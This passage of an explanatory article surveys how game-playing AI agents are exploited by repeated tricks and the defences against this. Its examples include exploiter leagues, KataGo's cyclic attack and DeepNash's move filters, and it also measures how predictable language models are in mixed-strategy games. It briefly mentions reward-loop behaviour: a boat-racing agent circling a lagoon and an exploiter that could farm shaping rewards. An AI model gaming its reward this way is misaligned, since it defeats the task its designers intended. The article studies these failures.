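| 10 | 2 | 3.2 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 2 | 5.3 | about 1 million |
| 50 | 2 | 25 | about 10¹⁵ |
| 100 | 2 | 321 | about 10³⁰ |

In a long enough maze, even a little noise at every junction wipes out almost all of the best policy's advantage over random wandering. (This is on a measure that gives less weight to later rewards.)

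General-purpose randomness can still happen to suit a particular problem. Many training methods give an agent an entropy bonus, which rewards it for spreading its choices over more actions. Ghosh and colleagues show that for some goal-finding problems, this bonus produces exactly the right mix of actions if the agent's uncertainty follows one particular pattern.

### Randomness where trained policies disagree

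Ghosh and colleagues also built an agent, LEEP, that varies its actions more when the best action is uncertain. They trained four policies, each on its own random sample of the training levels, and penalised each for differing too much from a combined policy. For each action, the combined policy takes the highest probability any of the four gives it, then scales these probabilities to add up to 100 per cent.

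If all four policies choose left 90 per cent of the time and right 10 per cent, so does the combined policy. If two of them choose left 90 per cent of the time and the other two choose right 90 per cent of the time, the combined policy chooses left and right equally often.

The researchers tested LEEP on four games from Procgen, a collection of simple video games with automatically generated levels. The agents trained on 200 levels of each game and then played new ones. Over five training runs, LEEP clearly beat a standard agent in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball. In BigFish it did about as well, and its results varied less between runs.

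The standard agent was trained with an entropy bonus, so it was also stochastic. The results therefore compare two ways of learning to vary actions, not randomness with no randomness.

In another test with only 50 training levels of Maze, the standard agent got worse on new levels as it trained, and ended up performing worse than the random policy it started with. LEEP avoided this decline.

Randomness does not explain all of LEEP's advantage. Part of it came from using several policies, since four policies trained without the penalty still beat the standard agent, though by less. Averaging the four policies' probabilities also worked less well than taking the highest. None of these games had an opponent that could study how LEEP played.

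### An invalid move that an agent kept repeating

An entropy bonus failed to prevent a loop in Lily's Garden, a mobile puzzle game in which players clear groups of matching pieces. In *Strategies for Using Proximal Policy Optimization in Mobile Puzzle Games*, Kristensen and Burelli (2020) wanted to train an agent to test levels for the game's designers. The agent could click any of 117 squares, but it lost points for invalid clicks, which left the board unchanged.

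The agent sampled each move according to probabilities based only on the current board. An invalid move left the board unchanged, so the probabilities stayed the same. A policy that gives one invalid move a probability of 99.99 per cent is still stochastic, but it takes 10,000 attempts on average to choose a different move.

With the default entropy bonus, the agent improved quickly at first. After 400,000 steps, its score collapsed because it kept choosing the same bad move. Each repetition added the same useless experience to its training data, so it had little chance to learn to choose differently.

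Kristensen and Burelli tried to add variety by making the bonus ten times larger and by randomly swapping the colours of the pieces. Both changes let the agent train for longer, and colour swapping helped it on some levels, but they did not stop it from repeating a move.

Starting a new game after 100 steps worked much better. Agents trained with this limit no longer got stuck, except for one that broke down for a different reason. The researchers had blocked that agent from making invalid moves, so when it eventually put all its probability on one, it had no move left to choose.

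A bonus for variety competes with the agent's other rewards, so it does not guarantee any minimum amount of randomness. Kristensen and Burelli suggest that the agent might also have broken the loop by making occasional random moves or by drawing moves without repeating failed ones, though they say either method would slow training considerably. The second method resembles Ghosh and colleagues' process of elimination.

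The loop occurred mainly in training, where the researchers could restart the game. An agent that gets stuck during a match against an opponent can't restart it.

### Random disturbances in Atari games

The Arcade Learning Environment is a set of Atari games that researchers use to test agents. In its original version, a game always started the same way, and the same sequence of actions always led to the same result. An agent could therefore score well by memorising a sequence of actions, without responding to the screen.

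*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) demonstrates this with the Brute, a program that searches for good sequences of actions and repeats the best one it has found. The paper compares it with DQN, a standard agent that responds to the screen.

They then introduced "sticky actions". At each step there was a 25 per cent chance that the game would ignore the agent's new action and repeat the previous one. Both programs trained from scratch with and without this noise, for 50 million frames each time. These are their average scores over the last 100 games of training:

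| Game | Brute without noise | Brute with noise | DQN without noise | DQN with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The noise ruined the Brute's scores but barely affected DQN's, because DQN could respond to what happened on the screen. A third program, which also responds to the screen, lost 10 to 19 per cent of its score in four of the five games.

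Machado and colleagues also reproduce results from Hausknecht and Stone (2015), who compared two versions of an agent on 61 Atari games, one trained with random disturbances and one without. The version trained with disturbances scored lower when the games ran normally. But it held up better when games began with a random delay, when random actions replaced some of the agent's own, and when the game repeated the agent's previous action.

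Training with noise therefore made the agent more robust but lowered its score in undisturbed games. The noise came from the game rather than from the agent's own choices. Making a trained agent choose less predictably is a different remedy, and Machado and colleagues warn that it can do harm in some games. In Q*bert, for example, a single wrong move can make the player's character fall off the edge of a pyramid and lose a life.

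They also report that Atari agents tend to score higher if they occasionally take a random action than if they always take the action they rate highest. One possible reason is that a random action sometimes frees a stuck agent, although their experiments do not test this.

Random disturbances are also a poor substitute for an opponent like MaNa, because they do not return whenever the agent's army leaves home. An agent could learn to cope with them very well without learning to deal with repeated raids.

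### How DeepNash learned to mix its choices

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a board and then tries to capture the other's flag. A piece's rank usually stays hidden until the piece attacks or is attacked, so an opponent who can predict the arrangement has a large advantage.

To stop self-play from cycling around a mixed equilibrium, Perolat and colleagues used a method called Regularised Nash Dynamics, which repeats three steps:

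1. Give each player a reference policy. A player loses some reward for choosing an action more often than its reference policy does, and its opponent gains the same amount.
2. Let both players learn, so that actions with better-than-average results become more common. The penalty makes the policies settle down.
3. Use the settled policies as the new reference policies, and start again.

Perolat and colleagues illustrate the method with matching pennies. Both players start by showing heads 99.9 per cent of the time. The researchers give the probabilities after the first round, and the later rows follow from the same rule.

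| Round | Even's chance of heads | Odd's chance of heads |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 89.6% | 26.3% |
| 2 | 47% | 39% |
| 3 | 48% | 50% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% |

In this simple form, the method provably reaches the equilibrium. DeepNash used a neural network to approximate the equilibrium in Stratego, training for about 7.2 million steps of 768 games each. Stratego is too large for anyone to check directly how close DeepNash came.

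The resulting policy can generate billions of different set-ups, but these are only a tiny fraction of the roughly 10⁶⁶ possible ones because most arrangements are bad. DeepNash almost always puts its flag on the back row, often surrounded by bombs, but occasionally leaves it unprotected. Vincent de Boer, a former world champion who worked on the project, agrees with occasionally doing so because it keeps opponents guessing near the end of the game. Action noise would have been much less selective and might have put the flag unprotected on the front row.

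DeepNash also varies its moves during a game. In one position, it chose between three moves, none of which captured a valuable enemy piece, probably because the capture would have revealed its own second-strongest piece.

In April 2022, DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games against people on Gravon, an online games platform, which put it third among the site's ranked Stratego players. It also won at least 97 per cent of its games against each of eight other Stratego programs. Even a perfect mixed strategy would probably lose some of these games. Most of DeepNash's few losses to one program came when that program's risky attempts at early captures succeeded by luck.

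These results show that an agent with a great deal of learned randomness can play at an expert level, but not how much the randomness contributed, because no version of DeepNash with less randomness played the same opponents. Fifty games in two weeks also gave people little time to look for a weakness.

A later agent, Ataraxos, defeated the most successful human Stratego player of all time by a large margin, according to *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025). It learned by self-play, like DeepNash, but also searched ahead during games. The win shows that Stratego agents had improved, but not how much random play contributed compared with better training or search.

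### Why DeepNash's makers removed unlikely moves

DeepNash's network gave even clear blunders a tiny probability. Perolat and colleagues point out that an opponent could keep its pieces safe, make harmless moves and wait for a blunder. The randomness therefore gives opponents a tactic they can repeat. A game can last up to 2,000 moves, and an agent with a 0.1 per cent chance of blundering on each move has a 63 per cent chance of blundering at least once in 1,000 moves.

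During play, the researchers' filter dropped any move with a probability below 3 per cent. It then rounded the remaining probabilities up to multiples of one sixteenth, starting with the likeliest move, and stopped when the total reached 100 per cent. For an invented set of five moves, it works like this:

| Move | Network's probability | After dropping moves below 3% | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|
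| A | 62% | 63.9% | 68.75% |
| B | 30% | 30.9% | 31.25% |
| C | 5% | 5.2% | 0 |
| D | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| E | 1% | 0 | 0 |

The agent still varies its play between A and B, but never makes the other three moves. Perolat and colleagues did not want to filter more heavily, because that would have made DeepNash too predictable. They also used a similar filter late in training.

The agent still made some obvious mistakes, so its developers added a rule that looks two moves ahead and removes moves that clearly make the position worse. The rule affected fewer than 1.5 per cent of DeepNash's turns on Gravon.

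This extra rule did not significantly improve DeepNash's results against a copy that lacked the rule. The researchers kept it because it seemed to prevent mistakes they had seen DeepNash make against people. A copy may be a poor test opponent because it has not learned to exploit rare errors. The researchers report no similar comparison for the 3 per cent cut, so its effect on DeepNash's win rate is unclear.

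### Testing noise against an exploiter

None of these experiments shows whether making AlphaStar or KataGo choose more randomly would protect it from a repeated trick. That would take a direct comparison between versions of one trained agent that differ only in how they choose their actions:

- one that always takes its most probable action
- one that samples from its learned probabilities
- one that samples from flatter probabilities, so that a 90:10 choice becomes 75:25, for example
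- one that replaces some of its actions with completely random ones

Researchers would then train a new exploiter against each version, with the same amount of training, and measure how often the exploiter won. They would also need to test each version against ordinary opponents to see how much the randomness weakened its general play.

Training a new exploiter each time is essential, because one that has memorised a sequence of moves could fail as soon as its target starts to vary, much as the Brute did when Machado and colleagues added noise. The randomness would then look protective even if an opponent who adapts could still beat the agent easily.

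The simulated robots that Gleave and colleagues attacked lost even though they sampled their actions. But without deterministic versions of the same robots for comparison, we cannot tell whether sampling helped.

For a trap like MaNa's, the test should also include an agent that makes one random choice at the start of each raid and sticks to it until the raid ends.

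## What else stops an agent from falling for the same trick?

Developers have trained agents against exploiters, added known attacks to their training, and limited how often an agent may repeat a move. An agent could also change how it responds during a game. Each remedy works against some tricks, but in Go, where researchers have tested defences most thoroughly, newly trained attackers still beat every defended program.

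### Training against exploiters

For the version of AlphaStar that reached Grandmaster in 2019, DeepMind used a league of agents with three different roles, which Vinyals and colleagues describe:

- Main agents were the ones DeepMind wanted to end up with. They trained against each other and against saved copies of every kind of agent in the league.
- Main exploiters played only against the current main agents, to find their weaknesses.
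- League exploiters played against saved copies from the whole league, to find weaknesses that many agents shared.

If an exploiter found a raid that a main agent handled badly, a copy of that exploiter joined the league, and the main agent had to keep playing against it. Main agents also played most often against the opponents that beat them most often. For example, if three saved opponents beat a main agent in 10, 20 and 70 per cent of games, the agent would play the third in 70 per cent of its games against them, and that share would fall as the agent learned to counter it.

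DeepMind periodically reset the exploiters to an agent that had only learned to imitate human games. This encouraged them to look for new weaknesses instead of refining an old trick. The full league had three main agents, three main exploiters and six league exploiters. It trained for 44 days and produced almost 900 saved players.

Vinyals and colleagues measured what the exploiters contributed by adding one kind at a time in a smaller experiment, with one map and only the Protoss faction:

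| League | Main agents' rating | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With both kinds of exploiter | 1,824 | 62% |

The rating comes from games against a separate set of test agents. Under the usual rating formula, an agent that leads another by 284 points should win about 84 per cent of their games. The last column is the researchers' measure of how exploitable each league is as a whole, and a higher figure means a less exploitable league.

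In the full league, the main exploiters won less often as training went on, probably because the main agents had become harder to exploit. The exploiters could also have become worse at finding weaknesses, but that would not explain why the main agents improved against agents outside the league, which DeepMind had trained to follow particular human strategies.

Exploiters do not need to be good all-round players. *Navigating the landscape of multiplayer games* groups 888 agents from the final league by their results against each other. Many specialised exploiters form a group of their own, and the main agents are generally stronger than the league exploiters.

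A league can only teach an agent to counter tricks that some exploiter finds. MaNa's raids would have been hard to find by trial and error, since one raid achieved little and the benefit came from repeating it. Even after league training, Ding's Street Fighter agents lost most of their games to a new exploiter, although these agents were much weaker players than AlphaStar.

The method also takes a lot of computation. *TStarBot-X* (2020), on another StarCraft II agent, tried to copy AlphaStar's league but could generate games at only 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed and learn from them at 1/30. So it used only one main agent and four exploiters.

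An agent can become very strong without a league. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent to play Generals.io, a real-time strategy game in which players cannot see the whole map. They used plain self-play for seven days on four graphics processors. The agent came first in all ten weekly rankings during two months on a public ladder, and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

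The longer match gave one person 256 games to look for a weakness, far more than MaNa had, but that person still won only 26 per cent of them. The total doesn't show whether the player won more often towards the end, as would happen if they had found a reliable trick.

### Finding weaknesses faster

An ordinary exploiter learns slowly because it finds out only at the end of a game whether its choices worked. Ubisoft, a video game company, gives the example of a chess move that loses the game five moves later. The player may not notice the mistake, but a good opponent immediately rates its own position as winning.

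Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Exploiter*, use this to train exploiters with less data. The exploiter can look inside its target's neural network and read the target's estimate of how well it is doing. After each action, the exploiter receives:

reward from the game − α × γ × the target's estimate of its prospects

Here α is a small weight, and γ is a number just below 1 that slightly discounts the future. The second term disappears when the game ends.

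Suppose a win is worth 10 points, a loss −10, and α is 0.01. One action leaves the target with an estimate of +6, and another leaves it with −4. If we ignore γ, the exploiter gets −0.06 for the first action and +0.04 for the second, so it learns to prefer the second long before the game is over.

Positive rewards of this kind could themselves produce a behavioural loop. The exploiter could keep the target in a bad position and repeatedly collect 0.04 points without finishing the game, like the boat-racing agent that circled a lagoon. The researchers therefore lower the extra term so that it can never be positive. In the example, the two actions now earn −0.16 and −0.06. The second is still better by the same amount, but repeating it now loses points.

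They tested the method in one-on-one duels between identical knights in Ubisoft's For Honor. The league contained only a main agent and a main exploiter. When an exploiter reached an 85 per cent win rate against a frozen copy of the main agent, it joined the main agent's training opponents, and a new exploiter started from scratch.

In each of three 24-hour runs, 11 Minimax Exploiters reached that level. At most nine exploiters with a bonus for landing hits or a penalty for taking them did so, and ordinary exploiters did worse. The gap was modest in a test of over 100 hours, where 16 Minimax Exploiters and 13 ordinary exploiters reached that level.

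The researchers then had the best main agents from each version of the league fight 1,000 duels against each other. The one trained against Minimax Exploiters won 80 per cent of its duels against the agent trained with ordinary exploiters, and 70 and 66 per cent against the other two, so it was the strongest of the four. To find out whether it was also the least exploitable, the researchers would have had to train a new exploiter against each finished agent.

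The method may also struggle to find the worst kind of blind spot, where the target estimates that it is almost certain to win. KataGo, for example, usually made this mistake during the cyclic attack. An exploiter guided by that estimate would have received close to the maximum penalty for most of a game it was going to win.

Bairamian and colleagues give the target's estimates little weight because they expect them to be inaccurate. A test with Connect 4 supports this choice. The target looked only three moves ahead, so its estimates were poor. An exploiter that relied entirely on those estimates failed to learn, while one that gave them a weight of 0.01 still learned much faster than an ordinary exploiter.

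### Patching a known attack

Once people have found a trick, developers can add it to the agent's training. KataGo's developer began doing this in December 2022. At first, 0.08 per cent of the program's self-play games started from hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack. The share later grew to a few tenths of a per cent as Go players found other versions of the attack. The retrained program no longer lost to the original attacker.

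In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues trained new attackers against this defence and two others.

One defence was to alternate between training KataGo and training its attacker for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18 per cent of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The attacker then trained against the improved KataGo.

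For the other, they built a new Go program using a vision transformer, a kind of neural network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's network instead processes the board in small neighbourhoods, and its developer suspected that this made it misjudge large rings of stones. The new program reached roughly the level of top human players and won two out of three games against professionals.

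| Defended program | Attacker | Search per move (visits) | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | new non-cyclic attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | new cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | new cyclic attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | attacker from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
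| KataGo after nine rounds | separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | new cyclic attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The programs used different amounts of search, so the table can't be used to rank the defences. The nine rounds of training clearly helped, because the separately trained attacker almost always lost when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits. But the attacker from the final round could still win often when KataGo searched much more.

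Most of the successful attackers used some form of the cyclic attack, varying the size or position of the ring or the arrangement of stones inside it. A person who understands the attack can handle all these versions about equally well, but KataGo seems to have learned separate responses to particular patterns.

The transformer also lost, so KataGo's type of network is probably not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play instead, because an agent that always faces an opponent that judges positions as it does has little reason to explore positions that both misjudge.

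New attacks also took much less computing power than training the defended programs. The non-cyclic attacker used 6 per cent as much as its target, and the separately trained attacker used less than 5 per cent.

Learning to resist a fixed attack took even less computing power. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much as training KataGo to resist them. If researchers could find attacks much faster, they could train an agent against far more of them, which might eventually cover enough variations.

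A developer who patched an agent against MaNa's raid would face a similar problem. After training against immortals in a transport, the agent might still bring its whole army home to meet a different flying unit or a raid on another part of its base.

### Rules against repetition

The non-cyclic attack on KataGo exploits a rule meant to prevent loops. Go's superko rule forbids a player from recreating an earlier whole-board position. In the attack, KataGo needlessly lets its opponent capture two stones and then needs to capture one back. The recapture would repeat an earlier position, so KataGo can't make it, and one of the attacker's lost groups comes back to life. KataGo trained with the superko rule, and its network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids.

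Developers can also restrict only the agent's repetition. DeepNash, the Stratego agent, often moved a piece back and forth between two squares to threaten a weaker enemy piece. Perolat and colleagues report that this annoyed human opponents and sometimes led to draws in games DeepNash could have won.

Stratego's official rules limit such moves but allow a few of them. The researchers added a stricter rule for DeepNash:

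1. DeepNash may threaten a piece by moving back and forth three times.
2. After that, it may make only one threatening move at a time with the same piece, against the same target, in the same two-by-two area.
3. If the target retreats, DeepNash can't immediately threaten it again unless it has no other move.

They also made a draw seem closer than it was. In their version of Stratego, a game ended in a draw after 200 moves without an attack, and DeepNash's network received r, the fraction of those moves already played, as an input. During matches, they replaced r with 1 − (1 − r)².

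| Moves since the last attack | True fraction (r) | Fraction DeepNash received | Equivalent number of moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 87.5 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 150 |
| 150 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 187.5 |
| 200 | 1 | 1 | 200 |

This encouraged DeepNash to attack sooner. It could work only because DeepNash had already learned to play differently as a draw approached.

Both changes suit loops that the agent starts. DeepNash chose to make the threats and could stop without putting itself at risk. The rule limiting its repeated threats does not apply to its opponent, who can still threaten one of DeepNash's pieces as often as Stratego's own rules permit. The rule also does not stop DeepNash from retreating every time.

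A rule that also banned repeated retreats could make things worse. In the raid game from the section on theory, the agent loses 1 point if it returns home during a raid and 4 points if it continues its attack during an invasion. Suppose the agent may return home at most three times in a row. An opponent who knows this can raid three times and then invade when the army can't return. The agent loses 7 points over the four attacks, compared with 4 if it always returns home.

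The agent needs a better response, such as leaving a detachment behind, and banning the old response does not give it one. A developer could write a rule that keeps a detachment at home after the third raid, but would have to know both the trick and how to counter it.

The evidence for DeepNash's restrictions comes mainly from what the researchers saw in games against people. Its results against other programs don't help much, because five of the eight sometimes broke Stratego's repetition rules, and the researchers allowed this but threw out any game that ended in a draw through endless repetition.

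### Changing the answer during play

Instead of following a fixed limit, an agent could notice that its answer is failing and try another. It would have to do four things:

1. Remember earlier situations, what it did in them, and what happened next.
2. Recognise a new situation as another case of the same thing, even if some details differ.
3. Work out whether its usual answer is costing it more than the alternatives would.
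4. Switch to a better answer, and switch back if the opponent changes tactics.

DeepNash's network receives a record of only the last 40 moves, and Perolat and colleagues found that this sometimes left out information it needed. They added a hand-written memory for a few common cases. For example, a spy can capture a marshal by attacking it, so if a piece next to a known marshal doesn't attack it, DeepNash treats that piece as a non-spy for the rest of the game.

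Searching ahead during a game does not by itself solve the second step. Ataraxos, the later Stratego agent described in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, uses a separate network to guess its opponent's hidden pieces. That network learned from Ataraxos's games against itself, so its guesses may be poor against someone who plays very differently.

Training can encourage an agent to respond more to what its opponent is doing during the game. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* adds opponent modelling to AlphaStar's league for this purpose. It also gives the exploiters specific goals, and reports that this makes them much better at finding weaknesses.

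The repeated rock-paper-scissors benchmark of Lanctot and colleagues tests adaptation more directly, because a player has many rounds to spot a pattern. Several kinds of learning agent found good counter-strategies to the hand-written programs but lost to the best of them. The best programs were also trying to predict their opponents, so they could predict a learning agent that adapted in a recognisable way.

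For example, suppose the agent in the raid game can only return home or continue its attack. Before each decision, it estimates the chance of a raid as (raids so far + 1) / (attacks so far + 2). Continuing is better on average if the chance of a raid is above 62.5 per cent, so the agent continues when its estimate is above that level and returns home otherwise.

An opponent who always raids gains almost nothing from this agent. The agent returns once, loses a point, and continues from then on, gaining 2 points each time. But an opponent who knows the formula can calculate what the agent will do next:

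| Attack | Agent's estimate of a raid | Agent's response | Opponent's choice | Agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | return | raid | −1 |
| 2 | 67% | continue | invade | −4 |
| 3 | 50% | return | raid | −1 |
| 4 | 60% | return | raid | −1 |
| 5 | 67% | continue | invade | −4 |

The agent loses every time. It adjusts its estimate sensibly after each attack, but the opponent makes the same adjustment and stays one step ahead. Over ten attacks, the totals are:

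| Agent | Against an opponent who always raids | Against an opponent who knows the agent's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Always returns | −10 | −10 |
| Returns 75% of the time, at random | −2.5 on average | −2.5 on average |
| Adapts by the formula | +17 | −22 |

An agent that adapts predictably turns a heavy loss into a large gain against a simple trick, but against an opponent who understands its rule for adapting, it does more than twice as badly as an agent that never adapts. MaNa would probably have been somewhere between these two cases. He could see some of AlphaStar's habits, but without its program he could not calculate its next response.

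A more complicated formula would be harder for a person to work out, but it would not remove the problem. *Game Derandomization* (2024) proves that for any deterministic program playing a repeated zero-sum game, another deterministic program can, over enough rounds, score more against it than a constant times the square root of the number of rounds, where the constant depends on the game. The proof shows that such an opponent exists, but not that a player could find it during a match.

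### Adapting without becoming predictable

An agent can avoid this trap by adjusting its probabilities as it learns while still drawing each response at random. Researchers judge such methods by their regret, which is how much worse the agent does than if it had used the single best response in hindsight every time. Perolat and colleagues describe methods that keep the total regret after T rounds below k√T, where k is a constant, so the average regret per round is below k/√T and shrinks towards zero as T grows.

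In the raid game, the best single response in hindsight averages at least −0.25 per attack, whatever mixture of raids and invasions the opponent used. An agent with low regret therefore gets nearly the same guarantee as the best random mixture. If the opponent always raids, the best response in hindsight is to continue, so the agent's average approaches +2. Over a long enough series, the agent gets most of the benefit of adapting without the heavy losses.

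The drawback is that the limit on average regret falls slowly, from about 0.32k after 10 rounds to 0.1k after 100 and 0.01k after 10,000. This limit is useful in a long rock-paper-scissors match, but a StarCraft player may face only a handful of similar raids in a game. The calculation also treats every attack as a separate round with the same payoffs, whereas MaNa's army was growing the whole time.

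An agent's losses while learning can matter more than the number of rounds it needs to learn. In *BL-WoLF*, Conitzer and Sandholm study a player who does not know exactly which game it is in, against an opponent who knows both the game and the player's learning method. They show that the player can guarantee a limit on its losses from learning in some families of games but not in others.

An agent could also adapt between games. Tseng and colleagues suggest updating a Go program while attackers are still searching for a way to beat it. Attackers would then have to keep finding new tricks, instead of training against a fixed copy and reusing one attack indefinitely. Updates between games would not help against a loop within a single game.

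### What the developers need to know in advance

The four remedies require different knowledge of the trick before the game begins:

| Remedy | What it needs in advance | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Training against exploiters | No example, but an exploiter must be able to find the trick | Tricks that exploiters do not find |
| Patching a known attack | At least one example, and preferably many variations | New versions of the same idea |
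| Rules against repetition | A definition of the repeated move, and a safe alternative | Loops that the opponent starts |
| Adapting during play | No example, but a way to recognise repetition and another answer to try | Opponents who can predict how the agent adapts |

DeepMind could have written a rule against MaNa's raid before the live game only if a developer had foreseen that marching home could become a problem. Exploiters might have discovered the raid without that foresight.

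Adapting during play is the only one of the four approaches that could deal with a trick nobody had found before the match, but it has to work quickly. If an opponent needs five raids to build a winning army, an agent that changes its response only after the fourth has already lost most of the time it could have saved.

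## Are language models predictable players too?

Most of the language models that researchers tested in 2025 and 2026 were easy to predict, even though they sample their moves and can reread the whole game before each one. Giving them a random-number tool helped, but several models often didn't use it when a large prize was at stake.

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and draws one. To play a game, it receives the rules and usually the earlier moves as text, then writes its next move. Its developers trained it mostly on general text and on giving useful answers, and seldom on the game itself.

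These differences give the model only limited protection. Sampling changes little if one move has almost all the probability, as happened with the puzzle agent in Lily's Garden. A record of the game helps only if the model draws the right conclusions from it. A model that never trained by self-play avoids the narrowing that self-play causes, but it may have picked up other habits elsewhere.

### Rock-paper-scissors before and after training for helpfulness

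Developers first train a base model to continue text, then train it further to follow instructions and give answers people like. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compares the base model Llama 3.1 with four versions that were further trained in different ways, testing each version at 8 and 70 billion parameters.

Each model played 500 ten-round games of rock-paper-scissors. Before every round, the adversary read the model's probabilities for its next move and played the move that beats the most likely one. If a model plays rock half the time and splits the rest evenly, this adversary plays paper, wins 50 per cent of rounds and loses 25 per cent. If the model plays rock 90 per cent of the time, the adversary wins 90 per cent of rounds and loses 5 per cent.

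The models also played hide-and-seek, choosing one of seven hiding places while the adversary searched the place the model was most likely to choose. The table shows the percentage of rounds each model won minus the percentage it lost.

| Further training | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
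| Tulu, example answers only | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tulu, preference training | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu, full training | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Meta's own training | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |
| Perfectly random play | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |

The base models did best in every column but were far from random. In rock-paper-scissors, they usually gave their most likely move a probability of about 50 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for random play. All the further-trained models were more predictable in some rounds than the base models ever were, and the larger of Meta's two was sometimes almost certain to play a particular move.

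The further-trained models also favored one move more strongly after a win or a tie than after a loss. The base models showed no such consistent pattern. An opponent who can't see the models' probabilities could still exploit this pattern, because both players know who won the last round.

West and Potts suggest that training for helpful answers causes the narrowing. Most questions in such training have a correct or preferred answer, so a model improves by putting more probability on it. This hurts when a good player should spread its choices. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the further-trained models strongly favoured 7. The base models also chose 7 most often, but by a much smaller margin, so the later training seems to have exaggerated an existing bias.

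Since all the versions started from the same base model, their differences must come from the further training. The comparison does not show which part of that training is responsible, or whether the training narrows other model families as much. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes another cause, an internal mechanism that favours cooperation over equilibrium play.

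The adversary also had an advantage over a normal opponent, who would have to estimate the model's probabilities from its past moves. And the models had to answer without reasoning first.

### Do newer models randomise when they should?

Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested six newer models that could reason before answering: Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. They played a version of matching pennies with unequal prizes. These are the prizes in one version:

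| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | Row $80, Column $10 | Row $10, Column $20 |
| Row plays Bottom | Row $10, Column $20 | Row $20, Column $10 |

In equilibrium, Row plays Top half the time, because any other mixture would give Column a better choice. Column plays Left only one time in eight. The $80 prize therefore changes how Column should play but not how Row should.

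When the large prize was eight times the basic prize, as it is here, the models still went for it, choosing Top as Row in 95 to 99.7 per cent of replies. People did much the same in an earlier experiment, choosing Top 96 per cent of the time.

If Row plays Top 97 per cent of the time, Column can always play Right and earn $19.70 on average, compared with $15 in equilibrium. Row then averages $10.30 instead of $18.75.

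The models often worked out the equilibrium and then argued for a single action. In a random sample of replies that Foster read, all 16 from Gemma and all 12 from Qwen did this. One Gemma reply noted that equilibrium play would mean flipping a coin, then continued, "But since I have to pick one," and chose Top.

Picking one action is not necessarily a mistake in a game played once, since both actions are equally good against an opponent who plays the equilibrium strategy. But many copies of the model make the same choice, so an opponent can learn the habit from one copy and use it against the others.

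Average frequencies can hide this predictability. When the large prize was only twice the basic one, the models playing Row almost always chose whichever action the prompt listed first. They still chose Top close to 50 per cent of the time overall, but only because Foster reversed the order in half the prompts.

### Instructions, memory and a random-number tool

Foster also gave the models a task with no opponent, to separate choosing the right mixture from carrying it out. The prompt told them to pick one letter with a stated probability and another letter otherwise. When the probabilities were unequal, Haiku and Gemini always picked the more likely letter, and Luna picked the less likely one in only 6 of 960 replies.

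Letting the models see their earlier choices improved the totals but created a new pattern. Over ten decisions with equal probabilities, five of the six models switched letters between 80 and 99 per cent of the time. All 48 of Gemma's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, whereas a fair coin would do that in about 12. An opponent who always bet on a switch would win most rounds against those five models.

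A tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1 largely solved this problem. With it, Haiku's average error fell from 16.8 percentage points to 2.1, about what chance alone would produce. The other five models improved by similar amounts.

The tool was less reliable in the matching-pennies game because the models could choose whether to use it. The table shows how often they used it when the large prize was four or eight times the basic one. It also shows whether an opponent could still earn more than in equilibrium, on average across all versions of the game.

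| Model | Decisions using the tool | Could an opponent still profit? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | nearly all | no clear gain |
| GPT-6 Luna | 85% | no clear gain |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 94% | yes |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 62% | yes |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 38% (largest prize only) | yes |
| Gemma 4 31B | 7% | yes |

The opponent's gain against the last four was about 4 to 14 per cent. Nemotron used the tool almost every time but still chose the wrong mixture as Column, so access to random numbers is not enough by itself. The gains are estimates from recorded choices, since no live opponent tried to exploit the models.

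### Can a language model notice an opponent's pattern?

In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) tested this with 50-round matches of a two-choice hide-and-seek game. The seeker gains a point for matching the hider's choice and loses one otherwise. Some opponents followed simple rules, such as repeating a winning choice and changing a losing one. Others predicted the model's next choice and updated their predictions as the match went on.

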